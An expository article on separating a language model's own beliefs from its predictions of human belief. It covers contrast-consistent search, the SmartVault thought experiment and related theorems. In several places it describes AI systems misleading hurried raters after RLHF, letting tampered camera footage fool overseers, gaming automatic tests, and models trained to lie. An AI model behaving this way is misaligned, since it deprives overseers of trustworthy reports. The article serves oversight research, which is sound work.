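# Separating a model's own knowledge from its prediction of human belief

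## Reading what a model takes to be true without labels

A language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. People now ask chatbots and coding assistants built on these models questions whose answers they cannot easily check. An answer can express the model's own belief, meaning what its internal picture of the world implies, or its predicted human belief, meaning its estimate of what a given person or group would believe the answer is. On most everyday questions the two agree, so it doesn't matter which one the model gives.

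A model's own knowledge and its prediction of human belief can differ on a question such as whether code is safe to connect to the internet. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually careful security work, contained a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it merely by connecting. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a program to secure important software, describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw. Before that discovery, an accurate prediction of what expert reviewers believed would have missed the flaw, and would have been of little use to someone deciding whether to run a firewall on OpenBSD. That person needs the model's own view. The model reported its finding, and the maintainers could examine the code and patch it. The problem is harder when people cannot confirm the answer afterwards and have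 to act on it anyway.

### How human errors get into a model's answers

To build a model, developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training sets that draw on material from all over the internet. In pre-training, the network reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimization procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next, and repeats this over the whole collection. This rewards the network for predicting the text accurately, whether or not the text is true. If the people who write about a subject are usually wrong about it, the best prediction of their next sentence is usually wrong too.

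*TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote to probe common misconceptions, showed that models of the time sometimes repeated them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest model answered with a superstition. Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions, although they did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. They may have learned the training text better, including its errors, or the questions may have happened to exploit some other weakness of large models. The results did not rule out either explanation.

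After pre-training, developers usually train the model further on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. This rewards truth only as far as the raters can recognize it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing these evaluators but not at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. People with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but raters are often in a hurry, and more time does not help on hard enough questions.

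A model that gives a wrong answer may not know the right one. There is still reason to look for the right answer inside the model, because being able to tell correct statements from incorrect ones helps it predict text such as the next step of a worked calculation or the rest of a reliable encyclopedia article. Training could therefore produce an internal representation of truth even where the model's output is false.

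### Activations and probes

A model turns input text into output text by computing long lists of numbers, layer by layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces these numbers by their usual name, activations. At a given layer and token, the activations form a list of some fixed length $d$, often several thousand, and we can think of this list as a point in $d$-dimensional space.

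A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from that point. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) chooses a layer, records the activations for many inputs, and trains an ordinary linear classifier to predict the property from them. A linear probe has a single direction in the space and measures how far along it each point lies. If true statements tend to lie at one end and false ones at the other, the probe can tell them apart without changing the model.

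Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and at which layer, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. Companies now also use them to monitor for misuse. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), probes are attractive because they need little extra computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

An ordinary probe needs labels, which are examples already marked true or false. Labels are fairly easy to get for questions people can answer, but they become scarce for harder ones. By late May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software, and the update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named human capacity to check, report and patch them as the bottleneck. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms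 had reviewed 1,900 of them, and about nine in ten of those were real. The company that compiled the figures warned that the reviewed cases were probably not a random sample. Of eight published flaws that the model had rated critical, only one kept that rating after independent scoring, so using the model's stated output as the label can't replace checking.

Labels can also be wrong, and adding reviewers will not always fix that. For nearly 80 years, mathematicians generally believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best way to place points in a plane to get the most pairs exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. Anyone who built a training set from expert opinion before then would have labeled the false statement as true, and a probe that fit such labels well would have learned what experts believed.

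Researchers have tried two ways around the shortage of labels. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on questions people can check, in the hope that it will also correctly answer questions they cannot. Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels at all. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the second approach. Paul Christiano and colleagues had already posed a similar problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to get a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that holds in the worst case, while Burns and colleagues studied what one could already do with existing models.

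### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses a rule of logic in place of labels: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, even if we don't know which one is. The method searches for a feature inside a model that follows this rule. It is based on the idea that few features would follow the rule as truth does, so the search might find truth.

The search starts from a set of yes-no questions $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ without answers. We turn each question into a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to get $x_i^+$ and "No" to get $x_i^-$. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". We know that one half of the pair is true and the other false, even if we don't know the answer to the question. We then run the model on each half and record its activations at the last token, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

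The two halves of a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, and the word is a nuisance. A probe that merely detected "Yes" would give opposite and confident answers on every pair, which is all that CCS is going to ask for. To prevent this, one normalizes the two groups separately, subtracting from each its own average:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

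Here $\mu^+$ is the average activation over all the "Yes" statements and $\mu^-$ is the average over all the "No" statements. After the subtraction both groups centre on zero, so the last word no longer separates them. But if "Yes" were the right answer to every question, every "Yes" statement would be true and every "No" statement false, so the subtraction would also remove the difference between true and false. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, but real ones are often imbalanced. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness of the method directly.

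The probe then turns each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1, which one reads as the probability that the statement is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(\theta^{\top}\tilde{\phi}(x) + b\right)$$

The vector $\theta$ is the probe's direction, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training has to find $\theta$ and $b$, and it does so by minimizing a loss with two terms. The consistency term penalizes a pair whose probabilities do not add up to one:

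$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2$$

A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence term makes that expensive by penalizing the smaller of the two probabilities:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2$$

The CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_{\text{consistency}} + L_{\text{confidence}}\right)$$

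For example, if the probe assigns 0.9 to the "Yes" statement and 0.2 to the "No" statement, the consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total loss of 0.05. If it assigns 0.5 to both, the consistency term is 0 but the confidence term is 0.25. If it assigns 0 to both, the confidence term is 0 but the consistency term is 1. The loss is computed without the correct answers, and it gets close to zero only when the probe assigns one statement a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

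Later work suggests that the confidence term does more than rule out the answer 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) took five datasets on which CCS works well and trained probes with one term at a time, using a symmetric version of the confidence term. Average accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% with consistency alone, but stayed between 81% and 100% with confidence alone. Blocking the all-0.5 solution by other means did not fix the consistency-only probes. Their explanation is that the confidence term draws the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and that contrast pairs tend to make truth one of those directions. On this account, CCS needs truth to be prominent in the activations as well as consistent. On some of the nine datasets they started with, the result changed with the probe's random starting point, and on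 a few it was close to guessing.

### Deciding which side means "true"

To answer a question, one combines the evidence from both halves of the pair:

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]$$

A value above 0.5 should mean "Yes", but the loss does not ensure this, because swapping the two probabilities in a pair, such as 0.95 and 0.05, leaves the loss unchanged. Training can therefore sort the questions correctly into two groups without determining which group has the answer "Yes".

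Burns and colleagues described a way to tell which side of a probe means "true" without labels, using compound statements. If the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the probe puts that joined statement is the false side. This works only if the model can evaluate compound statements, and the team presented it as possible in principle. In their own evaluation, they scored both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the two sides against the known answers and kept the better one. The published accuracies therefore use a small amount of label information, one choice between two options for each test set, and cannot fall below 50%. Canavan and colleagues made this choice in much the same way for their unsupervised probes in 2026.

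### What the 2022 experiments found

The experiments covered six models, all small by present standards, and ten datasets, including film reviews to classify as positive or negative, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, which means giving the model the question without worked examples and taking the answer it rates more probable. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for zero-shot prompting and 67.2% for zero-shot prompting calibrated to split its answers evenly between the two options. The four-point advantage that Burns and colleagues report in their abstract is over the calibrated version. These averages exclude T0, because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe with access to labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and that probe.

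Four points is a modest gain, and for one model, RoBERTa, CCS did about two points worse than prompting. People were surprised that a method using neither labels nor the model's output could compete at all. CCS also held up in one test where the output got worse. When the team put a list of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question, the calibrated accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The team noted that a list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the strangeness of the prompt may have caused the drop, and that most of the other models were not misled in the first place. The result is therefore not clear evidence that UnifiedQA represented the truth internally while saying false things.

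CCS is no longer the leading label-free method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a later one that matched or exceeded human supervision on a range of tasks. Canavan and colleagues then tested several label-free and easy-to-hard methods under conditions closer to real use and found that none performed reliably.

People already knew the answers to the questions in all ten of the 2022 datasets, so a probe that reads the model's own belief and one that reads its prediction of human belief would score about the same, and both would satisfy the loss. Burns and colleagues did not claim to distinguish a model's belief from what a human would say. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can also meet the consistency requirement.

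## Truth, the model's belief and its prediction of human belief

To say which of the two beliefs a probe reads, we need exact definitions. Suppose someone asks a question whose answer is $Y$, and the model has some information $x$ to go on, such as a document or a camera feed. The truth is the value that $Y$ actually has, whatever anyone thinks. The model's own belief is the value that its internal picture of the world makes most probable:

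$$y_{\text{model}} = \arg\max_{y} P(Y = y \mid x)$$

Here $P$ stands for the probabilities that follow from the model's picture of the world, and $\arg\max$ picks the answer with the highest one. For the predicted human belief, we first have to choose a person or group $h$. What that person would answer is another unknown, $B_h$, and the model's prediction is its most probable value:

$$y_{h} = \arg\max_{y} P(B_h = y \mid x)$$

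Both formulas use the same $P$, so the model's prediction of what a human believes is also one of the model's beliefs. It is a belief about a person rather than about the matter in question, and the model can be wrong about either.

The invented questions below concern a museum. The model has read the museum's records, and the people whose beliefs it predicts are the staff.

| Question | Truth | Model's belief | Predicted staff belief | Circumstances |
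|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the front door locked? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The guard and the door sensor agree. |
| Is the painting in Room 4 the original? | No | No | Yes | A forger swapped it, and the only sign is a small change in the weight on the wall sensor. |
| Does the lift still stick at the second floor? | Yes | No | Yes | The staff ride in it every day. The model trusts a repair record that a contractor filed for the wrong lift. |
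| Did the museum open before 1900? | No | Yes | Yes | The founder's memoir gives the wrong year, and every later source copies it. |
| How many people came on Saturday? | 412 | 430 | 500 | The model allows for the staff's habit of guessing high, but not by enough. |

With a yes-or-no question, at least two of the three answers have to agree. All three can differ only when there are more than two possible answers, as with the number of visitors.

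In the lift example, the model is wrong and the staff are right, so a probe that perfectly read the model's own belief would get the question wrong, while one that read the predicted staff belief would get it right. Accuracy on questions with known answers is therefore a poor way to tell which of the two beliefs a probe has found.

### Honesty and truthfulness

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it gives the actual value of $Y$, and honest if it gives the value that the speaker's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the speaker has observed. An honest model therefore reports $y_{\text{model}}$. Suppose the museum's model believes that the lift no longer sticks, when in fact it still does. Answering that the lift no longer sticks would be honest but not truthful. If the model instead answers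 that the lift does stick, because that is what the staff would say, its answer is truthful but not honest.

An honest answer can be false for two reasons, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and makes a wrong call when they are mistaken. Nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them, so he ignores their report and disallows a good goal. He had all the information he needed, but his model of where it came from was wrong.

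Under this definition, a speaker is honest if they state their best guess, regardless of how confident they are in it. If a model gives rain a probability of 40%, cloud 35% and sun 25%, the honest answer is "rain", even though that answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The definition could instead require the model to state all three probabilities, but Friedl and colleagues chose the simpler version, partly because chatbots mostly make plain assertions.

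They also prove that, under some technical conditions, an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if the agent is capable enough and its observations settle the answer. This is a good reason to want to know what very capable models in particular believe, but the result does not cover questions that the available evidence leaves open.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how a system could end up reporting the predicted human belief. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that people cannot work out how to operate it. The system therefore contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People look at predicted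 footage and judge whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to imitate these judgements, and the system searches for actions that this second model rates highly.

Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and leave the camera pointing at a convincing fake. The footage looks the same in both cases, so people approve of both. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to infer that someone will tamper with the scene, so the information people need is somewhere in its computation.

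To extract this information, the developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, they might let a much weaker AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when tampering is too clever for people to notice.

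Christiano and colleagues examine this hope in a simple imagined case where the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which, together with the probabilities of each variable given the ones it depends on. Anyone who knows the values of some variables can use the net to infer the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point, while the person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". Real networks are messier, but we shouldn't rely on a training method that fails even in this simple case.

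The reporter could answer in two ways. A direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into the person's terms. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond, and sets the person's location variable to match. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, feeds them into the person's net, and works out what the person would conclude.

Both reporters answer that the diamond is there when it is plainly safe, and that it is gone when a thief visibly carries it off. They agree on every case that people can judge correctly, including all the training data, so both get a perfect score. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. If the people labelling the training data make even one mistake, the human simulator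 scores better because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues consider penalties that might favour the direct translator, but none works in every case they can think of.

The direct translator reports the model's own belief, and the human simulator reports the predicted human belief. Neither report is always true, because a thief might fool the predictor as well as the human. Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator" because the grader need not be a person. For example, if automatic tests label code as correct or incorrect, a model may learn to predict whether the code passes the tests rather than whether it is correct.

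Language models usually have no separate reporter, because the network that predicts text also answers questions. Christiano and colleagues expected that if these models' workings became harder to understand as the models overtook people, it would be increasingly unclear whether they were explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say.

### Which human?

The prediction depends on who the person $h$ is, and $h$ could be anyone. Suppose a program has seven security flaws, and the model correctly believes there are seven. It expects the typical author of a web post about the program, who has only used it, to say that there are none. It expects an evaluator with ten minutes to find one, and a security expert with a week to find four. It expects a person with unlimited time to study the code to find six, because the seventh depends on a fault in the processor that doesn't appear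 in the code. All four predictions differ from the model's own belief.

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what the apparent author of a text would write, while human feedback rewards it for predicting the evaluator's judgement. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists properties that a probe might mistake for truth, including what most Westerners believe, what the scientific community accepts and what some particular person believes. A probe that does not follow popular opinion could still be tracking what the scientific community accepts.

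Using a better evaluator does not remove this limitation. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weak points, and the operator exploits one while the observer checks only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the question wrong, but it could get it right by imitating someone who checks all hundred. That reporter still fails if the AI later exploits physics that people do not know. If AI assistants teach the operator that physics, the reporter can imitate a person who has had the same lessons. Christiano and colleagues call all of these reporters human simulators. Each improvement is useful because it leaves fewer questions that the simulated person gets wrong, but they could not show that the number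 reaches zero.

Unlimited time would not bring it to zero either, since a person can fail to see something as well as fail to understand it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that measures its surroundings with lasers and sends the readings to its operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't make out any shapes in it, though they might reconstruct them with enough time. But someone watching footage from a camera pointed at a perfect fake could watch forever and learn nothing more about the diamond.

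### When the model's concepts are not ours

A direct translator needs something in the predictor's net that corresponds to the person's idea of a diamond, but there may be no neat match. This would be an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and the concepts people use. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the SmartVault work, describes learning to map between the two sets of concepts as the core difficulty.

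Some mismatches are only differences in level of detail. If a model represents atoms and we talk about chairs, the translation is long, but we can see roughly how to do it. Another model might forecast social trends from the way ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants, and someone might then ask it about an individual. Christiano and colleagues worry most that a model's way of representing things might have no simple relation to ours. They point out that much of what happens inside a large language model is already hard to recognize.

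A question can also lack a clear answer because our own concepts are wrong. For example, people might believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while a model represents viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the model whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues lean towards "yes" if the guests infected each other, because something real produces the pattern that people explain by miasma. They lean towards "no" if someone poisoned the guests by going down the guest list. But they consider the boundary fuzzy and would not count either answer as a failure of the method. They limit the problem to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what is going on.

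Even for those questions, they have no precise account of what the translation should do, or of why one should exist. Friedl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the model and the world have the same variables. Without that assumption, the definition of the model's belief can fail, because $P(Y = y \mid x)$ means nothing if no part of the model's picture corresponds to $Y$. The predicted human belief is less fragile, because what a person would say is text, and language models learn to predict text. So where the concepts match badly, the human simulator may be the easier of the two reporters to learn.

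### Whether there is a belief to find

A more basic objection is that a language model may have no beliefs at all. Emily Bender, Murray Shanahan and others have argued that a model only predicts which words follow which, without any notion of true and false. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that a system's goal does not determine how it reaches that goal. An investor may care only about making money and still need beliefs about companies to do so. A model may likewise track truth in order to predict text. They do not conclude that models have beliefs. Biologists and philosophers have described environments in which evolution would not favour accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann think whether language models have them is largely an empirical question.

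In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that models represent the world, and ask whether these representations are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pre-training shapes a model's internal states to predict text, so a false but simpler picture of the world would serve its purpose if it predicted the text better. They therefore argue that a model with only pre-training may have no beliefs, and that human feedback can give it some by rewarding truthfulness. But raters also accept wrong answers, as they did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. By the same reasoning, the feedback might produce states whose purpose is to match what raters accept, which is closer to a prediction of human belief.

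In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for judging whether it is useful to call an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet these standards to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires a representation of truth to be mostly right about things the model should know. Coherence requires it to respect logic and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In 2023 experiments, supervised probes did not find a coherent representation of truth. They were right about scientific facts just over 80% of the time, but only about 40% of the time once the statements contained negations. Training them on other negated sentences raised the second figure to between 53% and 60%.

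Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation as a belief when it decides what to output. Levinstein and Herrmann had explained why this is necessary with the example of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and keeps buying shares according to his own. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers that don't affect what the model does. Researchers can test for use by changing the model's activations. Suppose a model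 recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. If a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

These standards can rule out many bad candidates, but a representation of what most people believe could do well on all four. It would be accurate on the settled facts that researchers use for testing. It could also be coherent and cover every subject, and a model that predicts human writing would often use it. A test of use could distinguish it from the model's own belief only on tasks where success depends on facts that most people get wrong.

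Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no representation that meets the standards, in which case they see little point in talking of beliefs. Behavioural evidence has since moved somewhat in favour of belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that early models were too inconsistent for attributing beliefs to them to help much, but that highly capable models are coherent enough for such attributions to predict their behaviour well. A sceptic could accept that the attributions predict behaviour and still deny that the models believe anything. It is also somewhat unclear whose beliefs they would be, since a model can answer in character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to distinguish a model that only plays a role from one that has adopted the role's views.

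Even when a model has a hidden belief, current tools do not read it reliably. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The models' written reasoning had first been used to check those beliefs. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still did well, partly because the checks had favoured beliefs that show up in writing.

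### Clear cases of knowledge

Christiano and colleagues offer no theory of belief, but they reply that some cases are clear enough without one, and they give informal criteria for recognizing them. We can apply these criteria to the question of whether the vault's camera shows what is really there. The question is about something definite in the world, and "yes" and "no" are very different answers. Tampering has effects that people roughly understand, and the predictor can predict how people talk about it. Tampering also matters to the predictor's task, and some part of its computation reliably tracks it, which improves the predictions. Finally, this tracking matters in this case, because if the thief had come and left the camera alone, predicting footage of an undisturbed diamond would have been a bad mistake. When all of this holds and the reporter still says that the camera is working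 normally, they conclude that the system knew otherwise.

This answers well the claim that a model cannot know anything because it only predicts. The criteria count something as knowledge partly because it improves the model's predictions. They also do not require uniformity, so a model could know where the diamond is without having one internal direction for truth in general. In that case, a linear probe for such a direction would not find one.

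The criteria are much less useful for showing what a real model believes. The inventor of a thought experiment decides what happens inside the predictor, but in a real network someone has to find the part that tracks the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say they don't know how to test whether the criteria hold in an arbitrary case. They also don't regard the criteria as necessary for knowledge, so a model that fails them might still know the answer.

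The criteria are also easier to meet in the vault than in a language model. Tampering changes what the camera shows, so the predictor has to keep track of it. But if nobody who wrote about a program noticed its flaw, a language model could predict everything they wrote without representing the flaw. It might still represent the flaw because it learned to follow code from other examples, but its success at predicting those writers would be no evidence that it did. A model's skill at predicting text is therefore weakest as evidence that it has its own view when everyone who writes about a subject makes the same mistake, which is also when we most need that view.

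## Why logical consistency fits both

The case for CCS rests on the idea that few features inside a model follow the logic of truth. But a model's prediction of what people believe may follow the same logic, which gives an argument against any search that relies on consistency alone:

1. A search for consistency accepts any feature that is consistent enough, whatever the feature represents.
2. A good prediction of human belief is consistent enough.
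3. So the search cannot tell a prediction of human belief from the model's own belief.

The conclusion leaves open whether a given model contains both features, and whether something other than consistency might favour the right one.

### Four questions and two probes

Suppose a model knows the right answer to all four questions below and correctly expects most people to get the last two wrong. One probe reads the model's own belief, and another reads its prediction of what most people believe. In each contrast pair, each probe assigns 0.95 to the statement that is true according to the belief or prediction it reads, and 0.05 to the other statement.

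| Question | Model's belief | Outputs for "Yes" / "No" | Predicted human belief | Outputs for "Yes" / "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0.95 / 0.05 | Yes | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | No | 0.05 / 0.95 | No | 0.05 / 0.95 |
| Can the naked eye see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | No | 0.05 / 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Do botanists class bananas as berries? | Yes | 0.95 / 0.05 | No | 0.05 / 0.95 |

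When the answer is "Yes", the consistency and confidence terms for the pair are

$$\left[0.95-(1-0.05)\right]^2+\min\{0.95,\,0.05\}^2 = 0+0.0025$$

and when the answer is "No", they are

$$\left[0.05-(1-0.95)\right]^2+\min\{0.05,\,0.95\}^2 = 0+0.0025$$

Every pair adds the same amount to the loss for either probe, so the average loss is 0.0025 for both, although they give opposite answers to half the questions. Making both probes more confident would lower both losses equally.

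Deciding which side means "true" doesn't help either, because that step reverses all four answers at once. The human-belief probe gets two questions right both before and after the reversal.

### Two theorems about the loss

The four questions have $2^4 = 16$ possible sets of answers, and a probe that gave any of them with the same confidence would have the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved the general version. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could record whether the correct answer is "Yes", whether most people would say "Yes", or whether the question has an even number of letters. Their first theorem takes the probe

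$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1-h(q_i)$$

and shows that its loss is zero, the lowest possible, and that its answers are exactly those of $h$. To prove it, one puts these outputs into the loss:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q_i)-\left(1-(1-h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\,1-h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

The confidence term is zero because one of $h(q_i)$ and $1-h(q_i)$ is always zero.

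A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function only approaches those values. The second theorem therefore starts from any probe $p$, however confident. Let $f_p(q_i)$ be the answer it gives to each question, and let $g(q_i)$ be any other set of answers. We build a new probe by keeping the outputs where the two sets agree and reversing them where they differ:

$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = \begin{cases} p(x_i^{\pm}) & \text{if } f_p(q_i)=g(q_i)\\ 1-p(x_i^{\pm}) & \text{if } f_p(q_i)\neq g(q_i)\end{cases}$$

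The new probe gives the answers $g$ and has the same loss as $p$. So every probe for the model's own belief has a counterpart for predicted human belief with the same loss.

This proof uses a slightly different confidence term, $\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1-p(x_i^+),\, 1-p(x_i^-)\}^2$. The original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Subtracting outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the original term from 0.04 to 0.01, while the new term is 0.01 for both pairs. The change doesn't matter much to the argument, since swapping the two outputs in a pair reverses the answer without changing the original loss.

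The theorems establish the first premise for CCS, whose only logical requirement concerns a statement and its negation. They do not show that a linear probe could compute every such rule, or that training would find it. A linear probe can only read what varies along a direction in the activations, and there is probably no direction for questions with an even number of letters. Which of the readable rules it learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on one solution when several fit equally well. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the prompt, the optimization algorithm and the choice of model could all affect which rule is learned, and that nobody has a robust argument that it will be knowledge. A defender of CCS could reply that truth is usually the easiest of these features to find, which experiments can check.

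### What probes learned when there was a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorts data into clusters. They applied both to the difference between the activations for the two halves of each pair. They trained each method from 50 random starting points and scored how well it predicted the right answers and the distraction.

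In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. They randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods were good at telling whether a review was positive without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were added. PCA and k-means mostly separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, a substantial number of them perfectly.

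A probe for "Banana" can satisfy CCS even though the word appears in both halves of a pair. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both halves the same output, and the consistency term would penalize it. To get a low loss, the probe has to respond to a combination of words, with a high output for "positive" plus "Banana" or "negative" plus "Shed", and a low output for the other two combinations. Subtracting the averages removes the effect of "positive" and "negative" alone, but not the effect of combining them with another word. A better normalization could not simply remove all such combinations, because the right answer also depends on one, namely whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches the review.

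Opinions are common in real text, unlike the added word "Banana". In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews themselves. Chinchilla and T5 showed this pattern after one statement of her opinion. The instruction-trained T5 needed several repetitions, and its CCS probes still varied with their starting point.

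We should be careful about calling this a probe for Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues note that it may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the claim matches the one in Alice's opinion. That would explain the results equally well, and it wouldn't require the model to represent what anyone believes.

In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion of the test item. Chinchilla had to choose between two topics for a short text, after three worked examples in which Alice chose. She was right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". Half the test texts were about companies. On those, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give instead of the correct one. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and they did relatively well on the other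 topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic even for companies.

Matching words cannot explain this result, but the wording of the prompt might. Each contrast pair ended by stating which choice Alice makes. If she avoids the correct answer, the sentence saying she chooses the wrong topic is true. A probe that matched her choices may therefore have detected the model's own belief about what Alice says. The effect also did not appear clearly in the other two models. T5's probes mostly learned to separate companies from everything else, and the instruction-trained version's probes stayed accurate on both kinds of text. The experiment is suggestive, but weaker evidence than the two that inserted words into the prompt.

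Together, the experiments are good evidence that prominence matters more than consistency in determining what CCS finds. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than expected from their accuracies alone. They cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the 2022 experiments. This fits Schouten and Bloem's later finding that CCS depends on truth being a direction of large variation.

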